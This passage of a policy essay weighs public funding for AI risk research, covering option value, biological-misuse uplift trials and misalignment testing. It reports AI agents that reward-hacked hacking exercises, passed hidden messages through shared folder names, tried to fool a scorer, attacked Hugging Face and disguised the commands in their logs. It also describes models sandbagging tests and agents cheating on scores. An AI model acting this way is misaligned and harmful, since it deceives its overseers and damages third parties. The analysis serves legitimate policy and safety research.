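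AI could involve both kinds of irreversibility. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy. Rules can also be hard to undo, because companies build their businesses around them and legislatures are slow to return to a subject. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where a government can waste money it can't recover or allow warming it can't reverse. Option value is a reason for a government to look for the choice that is easier to undo, but the government still has to work out which choice that is.

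In the worked example, suppose that the government can impose the rules now, commission the 80% study, and repeal the rules if the study gives the all-clear, recovering half their cost. This policy has an expected cost of 8.3, compared with 10 for rules that can't be repealed. Waiting without rules is then better only if a dangerous technology has less than about a 51% chance of causing harm early, compared with 75% when the rules can't be repealed. A sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, is one way to make rules easier to undo.

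*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that, for a choice between full development and none, option value cannot exceed the value of what might be learned. There is no point in leaving a forest standing to learn what it contains if nobody can find out. Similarly, a government that delays AI rules to keep its options open, but pays nobody to investigate the danger, may know little more when it makes the later decision than it did at the start.

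### What if people learn only by building?

The original argument for waiting, made by Arrow and Fisher, assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. That assumption may not hold for AI. Sometimes people can learn about a project only by carrying it out. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, showed that the case for holding back may then disappear, and used the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A government that forbids all releases while it waits for evidence may prevent the only events that could provide it.

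AI probably falls somewhere between the two cases. Companies learn about a model's faults by training it and releasing it to millions of people, but outside researchers can also study existing models without anyone building more capable ones. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting in a mathematical model of a company deciding how fast to scale up a technology. The company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to other people. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits.

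In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator's best policy is an "adaptive speed limit". The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology itself, given what it currently knows. It sets that level as a cap, which it raises as good news arrives. Companies may go more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps to keep their options open in case bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it to have.

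The guarantee does not cover uncertainty about the danger itself, because the regulator still begins with a probability that the technology is harmful. A cap is also a binding rule, so a research body could not impose it. Research would still matter a great deal, because the regulator sets the cap based on what it knows. Without new information about the danger, the regulator would have much less reason to raise or lower the cap.

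### Radical optionality

The fullest attempt to turn these ideas into a programme for AI comes from two authors who work on AI and law. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. This means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
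2. People are profoundly uncertain about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should handle them.
3. A technology with such large military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The case for preparing now depends mainly on the fourth assumption. If a government could hire a hundred experts and build secure testing facilities in a week, it could wait until it needed them. Winter and Bullock support the assumption by pointing out that private employers can pay many times what governments offer and that government hiring procedures are slow and outdated.

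One argument against writing detailed rules today rests on past failures to predict technology. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home taping, and the spread of personal computers soon made most of it obsolete. Another example is SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. The bill's drafters had good reasons for the $100 million threshold at the time, since it reassured small companies that the rules would not apply to them.

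Winter and Bullock propose that governments hire more technical staff, test models, share information with allies, help companies protect their models from theft, and protect employees who report dangers. They also want companies to publish their safety policies, report to government, and later undergo audits. The burden of reporting can be small. They estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

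This programme goes beyond a research body. Such a body could test models and hire scientists, but reporting duties and audits require legal compulsion. They are evidence-seeking policies, meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce information. Someone could accept the research and reject the compulsion, although Winter and Bullock think both would cost little compared with the value of what a government would learn.

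The four assumptions do not include that research will reduce the uncertainty. An institution may spend years building expertise and still be unable to say whether a particular system is dangerous. That expertise might be useful anyway, because officials who understand the technology can write better emergency rules. But this is the value of competence rather than of information, and it depends on the third assumption, that governments will eventually have to regulate.

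Governments must also know when to use the capacity. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" commitments, rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. For instance, a government could decide in advance to keep a model off the market if it passes a certain test of dangerous ability. This would stop officials from ignoring a warning out of inertia, but they would have to choose the right test years ahead, a kind of prediction that governments make badly, according to the essay.

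### Is almost any spending justified?

Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because it asks governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open. They argue that the spending would be justified a thousand times over if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money and a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the transition to transformative AI.

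That conclusion doesn't follow from the probabilities alone, because "some positive impact" could be any size. A 5% chance of success returns a thousand times the cost on average only if success is worth 20,000 times the cost. For a $100 million programme, that is $2 trillion, which is possible if the programme helped to prevent a major disaster. For a $100 billion programme, it is $2,000 trillion, more than ten times the world's annual output. The argument gets weaker as the sum gets larger, so it can't justify almost unlimited spending.

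The worked example has a similar limit. At a 10% chance of danger, even perfect knowledge is worth only 9, so the government should pay no more than that for any amount of research. If it has already bought a study that is nearly always right, another is worth very little. A small chance of danger can also make a study worthless, as it did at 0.1%, unless the harm is large enough to make up for it. This qualifies Bullock's (2026) claim, in a shorter article about the essay, that the case was overwhelmingly strong for anyone who saw "even a small chance" of such AI arriving.

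In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) started from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of preventing one death. On that basis, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's income per head. He then modeled people giving up some consumption for a decade to reduce a single risk of extinction. In his baseline case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the model gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in that case was to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that spending should be far higher than it is now, at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

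The assumptions in his paper do not seem to support such a large figure. In the baseline case, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in the model, would return less than they cost. The model appears to use ten-year periods for spending but single years for the value of a life, which would make the spending look about ten times as worthwhile as it is. Very large spending could still be right if the risk were much higher than 1%, if safety measures worked much better, or if the calculation included future generations.

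Jones found that the best amount was zero in some cases, mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He also studied spending that reduces a risk of known size, and research to discover the size of the risk is only part of that spending. His work is therefore better evidence that the best amount depends on uncertain inputs than that it is 1% or 15.8%.

The same value of life supports modest spending much more strongly. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million per life, a programme costing $100 million would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 34 million. Spending $310 billion would have to reduce it by about one in 11,000. A research institution of ordinary size would therefore need to reduce the risk only very slightly to justify its budget, though it may be impossible to tell whether it has done so.

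Nobody can measure a change of one in 34 million. An equally small change in the wrong direction is also hard to rule out, for example if an institute mistakenly declared a dangerous model harmless and officials relaxed. Winter and Bullock make a similar point against the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of certainty is no reason to delay protection. They say that an enormous possible harm doesn't settle what to do, since restrictions could themselves make a catastrophe more likely. Their own case for spending has the same weakness. They limit it to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but a government needs evidence to know which measures those are.

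Political capital is limited, as money is. Winter and Bullock mention that the US Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. A government that set almost no limit on the political capital it used for AI would have little left for pandemics or nuclear weapons, where the same reasoning about huge harms applies.

A libertarian might object to the capacity itself, because a government that is able to intervene may start looking for reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock accept that officials could abuse their new powers. They cite a dispute in which they think the US government appeared to be using emergency powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. For this reason they left broader emergency powers out of their programme, and they want elected politicians to supervise the rest. A body that can only do research poses less danger, although its findings could still help a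 government misuse its other powers.

### The same conclusion from the opposite view of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor support much of this programme but reject the view of AI behind it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, because companies need time to reorganise work around a new technology and will not trust it with important decisions until it has proved reliable. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic new policies.

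They nonetheless want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy aim. Their reason depends on a distinction between two kinds of probability. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the question. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, further observation is unlikely to settle the question, because the answer depends on events that have not happened yet.

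Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. They call the risk "speculative", meaning that it may be zero and that research might show whether it is. In this sense, the word gives a reason to study a danger, though people often use it to dismiss one. If the risk is zero, research could prevent a great deal of needless regulation.

The comparison with YR4 is too hopeful in one respect, because AI researchers have no agreed model for deciding which measurements to take. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that evidence will resolve the differences between the two camps. Their position is consistent only if research can answer some narrower questions, such as whether a certain kind of system deceives its testers, while the larger disagreement continues.

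They recommend paying for research on risks, including joint projects between people with opposing views. They also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails, which may require evidence-seeking policies, and to tell researchers which kinds of evidence would be useful. When governments consider any AI policy, they should take into account how it would affect the evidence available. For example, open models make it easier for outsiders to study risks, while closed models make it easier to monitor how people use them.

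Since the two camps are unlikely to agree, Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help however AI develops. Their "no regret" policies include risk research, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this list matches what Winter and Bullock recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the camps would not work, because some measures against one danger make another worse. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems.

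"No regret" is a slight exaggeration. If AI turns out to be harmless, a government will have spent money on risk research that it could have spent on hospitals. In the worked example, a study that costs 1 and changes no decision brings a regret of 1. But that is far below the regret of 10 from needless rules or 90 from an unprevented disaster, and people with very different beliefs can accept a loss of that kind. A government can therefore defend the spending to sceptics without first convincing them that the danger is real.

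The two camps disagree, though, about what the researchers should study. Winter and Bullock want governments to test the most capable models, in case a dangerous ability appears. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research already concentrates on harmful abilities, and that very little is known about how criminals and other attackers use AI. Researchers who rely on evidence about today's attackers could miss a danger from systems not yet built, but those who rely on laboratory tests could raise alarms about abilities that nobody would manage to use. A research body with a limited budget would have to decide how much of each kind of research to do.

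## How much of the uncertainty research can remove: biological misuse and misalignment compared

Premise 3 of the argument for a research body is that research can supply the missing knowledge in time. This is more plausible for biological misuse than for misalignment. Researchers can divide biological misuse into smaller questions and run experiments on several of them. Misalignment is harder to study because much of the worry concerns systems that don't exist yet.

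Someone planning a biological attack would have to obtain materials, succeed at laboratory work and spread the result. AI might help greatly with one of these steps and hardly at all with another. Experimenters can test a single step by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. This measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had.

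### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

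Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main test. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further into a task even if they never finished it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

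Nine successes are too few for a useful comparison. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

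Under that range, if 10 in 100 novices would succeed at some task without AI, between about 7 and 26 would succeed with it. At the low end, AI reduces their chances, perhaps because novices follow confident but mistaken advice. A government could reasonably do nothing if the lowest figure were correct and restrict the models if the highest were.

The trial did make a very large effect unlikely for the models it covered, and a tenfold increase is far outside the range. But suppose an official would restrict any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success. If the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, the published figures imply about a 13% chance that these models met that threshold. The official would still have to decide whether a 13% chance justifies restricting them.

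A bigger trial would narrow the range. Hong and colleagues planned theirs on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were far too high, and because the trial's size was based on the first, it had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. A rough calculation suggests that a trial would need about 700 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

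The failed forecasts also support doing such research. Informed people expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and eight weeks of laboratory work gave them a reason to revise that estimate.

Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and the materials, and let them tackle the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to arrange all of this, but might also have more than eight weeks and more skill at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most capable models could do.

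### Why a reassuring result goes out of date

OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models before the trial ended, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Such delays are hard to avoid. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller trial with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that these studies are difficult to do well and can take months to plan and run. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the organisation behind the larger trial, recommends repeating it regularly because both the models and people's skill in using them will change.

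A finding that AI helps novices will probably stay true as models improve, unless companies find better ways to block dangerous requests, but a finding that it doesn't help them could be wrong within a year. Governments therefore need to repeat studies that found no help more often than studies that found some.

Evidence about written work has been less reassuring than the laboratory trial. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two groups of people without a scientific background who wrote instructions for recovering a virus, one using leading AI models and the other using only the internet. AI multiplied the odds of writing feasible instructions by 4.7, with a range from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of people could do it with the internet alone, about 34% would be able to with AI.

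These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, because writing good instructions is easier than carrying them out. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's unpublished studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. AISI said it hoped to release more of these results. Without them, outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or whether it conflicts with the public trial.

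Researchers can use the same method for other kinds of misuse. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that AISI commissioned, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI.

### What Anthropic concluded about newer models

No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using the models of 2026. Developers do assess their models before release, but mainly with written tests and planning exercises. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5, published in June 2026, used two thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise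 need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic was not fully confident whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, and treated it as though it had. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and improve the team's chances of success.

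The evidence for that second judgement was mixed. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were experts on plant disease. Two of the three pairs without that expertise produced better plans than all three pairs with it. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

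The samples of six pairs and five teams were very small, and the time saved in the first exercise is the graders' guess. The exercises also produced only plans and involved no laboratory work, which is where most participants in the 2025 trial had failed. Anthropic was judging a product it wanted to sell, although a company that only wanted a clean result would probably not have published such an uncertain one.

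Companies can at least reach these judgements quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic put its Opus 5 model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and in September it gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating "with some uncertainty". It had assessed three models in four months, while Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from their first session to publication. At present, a government can get fairly strong evidence only about old models and must rely on weaker evidence about new ones.

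### Why misalignment is harder to test

Uplift trials for biological misuse measure people's performance, but misalignment research has to measure the model itself, whose behaviour may depend on whether it recognises a test. A model that behaves well in tests might behave differently when it runs a company's computers.

This problem can also affect research on biological misuse, because any test of what a model can do is unreliable if the model may not be trying. Anthropic ran some of its tests of Mythos 5 on a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. On a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks, that version still considered refusing or deliberately doing badly. Anthropic didn't think this had changed its conclusions much.

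Researchers also have to test weaker systems than the ones people worry about most, and judge how far the results carry over. If a fault appears only when a system can plan for several days, testing a system that loses track of its plan after an hour won't reveal it.

AISI has tested models for abilities they would need to escape control. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60%. AISI also found that models could sometimes hide their abilities by underperforming in a test when told to. It found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or hide their abilities.

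These tests show that the abilities are growing, at least in simplified versions of the tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would use them. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, but researchers can't establish that it never will just by watching it behave well many times. Hidden underperformance is especially hard to rule out, since a model that was good at it would look less capable. The tests also covered only models released up to October 2025.

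### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

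OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. This was an accident, but it meant that many agents could pass only by cheating.

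The attack developed in several steps:

1. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents all downloaded software from the same internal store. They found that they could leave messages for one another there in the names of folders. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.
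3. After reading a paper about ExploitGym, they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and reject those that came from cheating. They began looking for ways to fool it.
4. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI had never set up the check. Words like "expected" here describe the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. In it, they recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined it anyway. Some also developed a way to make the record of their work show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the records METR examined contained small tests of this technique.

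The investigation shows that agents can organise a large, unauthorised operation against a real company without any person telling them to, a question earlier tests had left open. The attack was neither self-replication nor underperformance in a test, so it does not contradict AISI's earlier finding, but it does make good behaviour in earlier tests less reassuring.

Everything the agents did that METR could trace was aimed at passing the exercise, so the attack doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake. It also wasn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people could still stop the agents, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

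METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave three important questions out of the investigation: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Changing that training might be enough if it caused the problem, but if the cause was extreme persistence at any task, the problem could get worse as companies build more persistent agents.

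More research could probably distinguish between these explanations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would deal with the cause. METR said such an investigation might take weeks or months.

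The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own view of what it was doing. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

### Reducing ten known faults

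Research on misalignment can reduce the danger as well as measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could do some of this work. They chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

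For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to two days. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small AI model, spent about 30 minutes training it, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again. On each test, the program measured how much of the gap between the model's original performance and a perfect score the training had closed. A model that improved from 60% to 80%, for example, had closed half the gap. The final score combined three to five tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on even one of them.

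For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test they had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced researchers to suggest methods for seven of the faults, and for each one the agents found something better, after about six hours on average. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they made roughly 150 attempts while each person had only one. However, the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

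If such agents work as well on other faults, research might keep up with new models better than it does now. In another experiment that gives this some support, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The retrained model scored 65% for good behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same score, so 65% may overstate the improvement. Chen and Kirchner were both working at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, and other researchers have yet to report similar results.

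The method works only on faults that someone has already identified and can measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents can't work on a fault that is new or very rare, and that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began as reward hacking, one of the ten faults, but hundreds of agents developed it over several days, which a short test of one small model would not have shown.

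The study also doesn't show that the improvements would survive extensive further training, or that a model with better scores would behave better in ordinary use. A few of the agents cheated. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an old method to try for a luckier score. They do not think their agents were trying hard to avoid detection, so the same checks might miss cheating by an agent that tried harder to hide it.

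*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem with relying on AI to make AI safe. Much of this research involves judgements that people find hard to check, such as whether a collection of test results shows that a system is safe. AI systems doing this research could make a mistake that convinces everyone, including other AI systems, even if none of them was trying to deceive anybody. People would then be confident in a system that was still dangerous. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks with a clear score, so their success is little evidence about tasks without one.

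### What study can settle and what only events will

Further measurement could settle whether a certain model helps novices misuse biology, just as it could settle whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. But a lot of the uncertainty about AI comes from choices that people have not made yet. Researchers cannot measure how many people will attempt a biological attack in 2035, or how a company will train a model it has not designed.

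| Question | What research can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an existing model help novices? | Run randomised trials | How much later models will help |
| Will anyone use AI in a biological attack? | Study past attackers and the obstacles they met | What particular people will decide to do |
| Can existing agents evade their developers' controls? | Test them and investigate incidents | How they behave in situations nobody has tried |
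| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Examine how OpenAI trained them | Whether other training would have the same effect |
| Will future systems be misaligned? | Study weaker systems and develop remedies | How companies will build the systems, and whether the remedies will work on them |

The last question will get easier to study as the systems are built. Once a company has trained a model, researchers can test it instead of guessing from earlier models. But they may have only a short time before the company releases it or starts using it internally. The OpenAI model behind most of the July attack was not meant for public release, and it did its damage during testing.

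Research can also reduce the need for prediction. Developers don't need to predict every fault in a future model if they can reliably detect and correct faults as they appear. Similarly, a government that can't predict who will attempt a biological attack can still find out which obstacles stop most people and try to keep them in place. Research can therefore be useful even if the probability of catastrophe stays as disputed as it is now.

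An event can answer a question that years of study have left open, but it may also do serious harm. Researchers learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack, with fairly little harm done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. If it is the last, waiting for clearer evidence from events would be dangerous. But smaller incidents might equally well continue for years and give developers time to correct the faults, and one incident can't show which will happen.

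### Can research make people less certain?

A good study can leave people less sure than before. In the earlier example, an alarm moved officials closer to even odds, although the study reduced their uncertainty on average. But that example assumed officials already knew all the possibilities and only had to decide between them.

Research on AI often adds possibilities to consider, and could easily leave someone less confident of any single estimate. Before July 2026, someone assessing the danger of an AI agent might have considered only what that agent could do alone. After reading METR's findings, they would also have to consider what hundreds of agents could do together, whether those agents could alter the records of their work, and whether they could trust an AI model to analyse those records. Each of these is a new way for a safety measure to fail.

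Research can leave people less certain, which is an improvement if their earlier confidence was unjustified. A company that had relied on keeping its agents apart, for example, could then check whether they share any software. But governments should not fund a research body on the promise that its estimates will steadily converge. Governments that expect this may treat each new question as proof that the work has failed, or as an excuse to delay a decision until the research is finished.

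Testing can also cause harm directly. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability. To learn what a capable system will do, researchers have to give it some freedom to act, and they can't always be sure their precautions will hold. A research body that ran such tests would need security good enough for the most dangerous system it intended to study.

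## Why the research should be public, and why it might need a body of its own

Companies already pay for much of the research on AI risks. OpenAI was running its own tests when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic assessed three of its models for biological misuse within four months. A government that wants to fund such work has to explain what companies would leave undone. If it also wants to create a new institution, it has to explain why it can't give the money to universities or an existing agency.

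### Why companies buy too little knowledge

The usual economic case for public research comes from two American economists. Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that companies spend too little on basic research because much of the benefit goes to other people. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Knowledge is close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use without using it up and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid.

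Suppose a study of how AI models deceive their testers would cost £10 million. It would be worth £4 million to each of five developers and £30 million to everyone else, who would be safer. The study would be worth five times its cost, but no developer would pay for it alone. All five would gain if they shared the bill, but each would gain more by letting the other four pay. A government can solve this problem by funding the study through taxes and publishing the result.

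*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Exploratory safety research probably benefits many people who didn't pay for it, and most of the cost comes before any results. The paper calls public grants essential for this reason. It also suggests that a law could require developers to insure themselves through a company they jointly own, which would then have a reason to fund safety research for all of them. The public-good argument shows that somebody has to pool the cost, and a government is the most obvious candidate but not the only one.

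Companies can also underinvest in preventing everyday faults. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, it harms the agency's reputation, not the supplier's. The agencies will pay more for a safer model, but the supplier has to bargain with them over the price. If safety training would cost the supplier 6 and save the agencies 10, a supplier that could capture only half the saving would get 5 and would not do the training.

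Tsoy found that the supplier may therefore invest too little, while competition generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. He left catastrophic risks out of the model. The shortfall is probably larger for these risks, because most victims of an epidemic would not be customers of either the supplier or the agencies.

### What developers gain from safety research

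Developers have good reason to pay for some kinds of safety research. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful to customers, so companies don't need subsidies to do this kind of research.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback and 19 were about working out what happens inside a model. Only one was about "model organisms", which are simple AI systems that researchers train to have a fault, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. None was mainly about the dangers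 of AI systems interacting with each other.

The companies' incentives could explain this pattern. A developer learns little from a model organism about making a better product, and legislators may use it as evidence for new rules. Building one could also expose the company to liability, since a court may be more likely to find it negligent if it knew about a fault before the fault caused harm. When several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so no single company has much reason to study how to prevent such accidents.

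These counts leave out unpublished research, and the search missed some work Google DeepMind had done on interacting systems. The counts are also two years old, and companies have since disclosed some unwelcome findings, such as Anthropic's doubts about Mythos 5. But the lack of papers on interacting systems looks more serious now that about 700 agents have taken part in an attack on a real company.

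*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities and found a different gap. The companies were increasingly concentrating on training and testing models before release, and paying less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study also found significant gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation and addictive features. Public money alone would not fill these gaps, because the companies hold the records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommended giving outside researchers more access to that data.

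### Conflicts of interest and secret knowledge

Even when companies do enough research, other people may not be able to trust it. A company that tests its own product decides how hard to look for faults. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company could design tests that seem rigorous but are easy to pass. An outside evaluator paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again.

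A developer might miss a danger it would rather not find, but an outsider might miss the same danger through lack of skill. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some developers claim they can test their models better than outsiders can, because they know how to get the best performance out of them.

Outside evaluators also depend on the people they are evaluating. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, evaluators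 learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

A publicly funded body doesn't need developers' fees, but the government's own interests may bias it. Ministers who want their country's companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that those companies' models are dangerous. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can deal with financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain.

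The need for secret knowledge is a better reason for a government to do some of the testing itself. To test whether a model could help someone design a weapon whose design is unpublished, a tester has to know which answers are correct, and the questions alone might help an attacker. A government that sends its questions to a company risks leaking them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this as an unsolved problem and suggests that companies could guarantee that they will delete the data, or let officials test the models on government computers in secure facilities.

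This reason conflicts with the public-good argument, which depends on many people using the results. A government can't publish everything it learns about weapons. Outsiders can't check or build on results they can't see, such as those of AISI's unpublished studies of novices. Secret research can still protect the public if officials and developers act on it, but it contributes much less to science.

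### Four ways to spend the money

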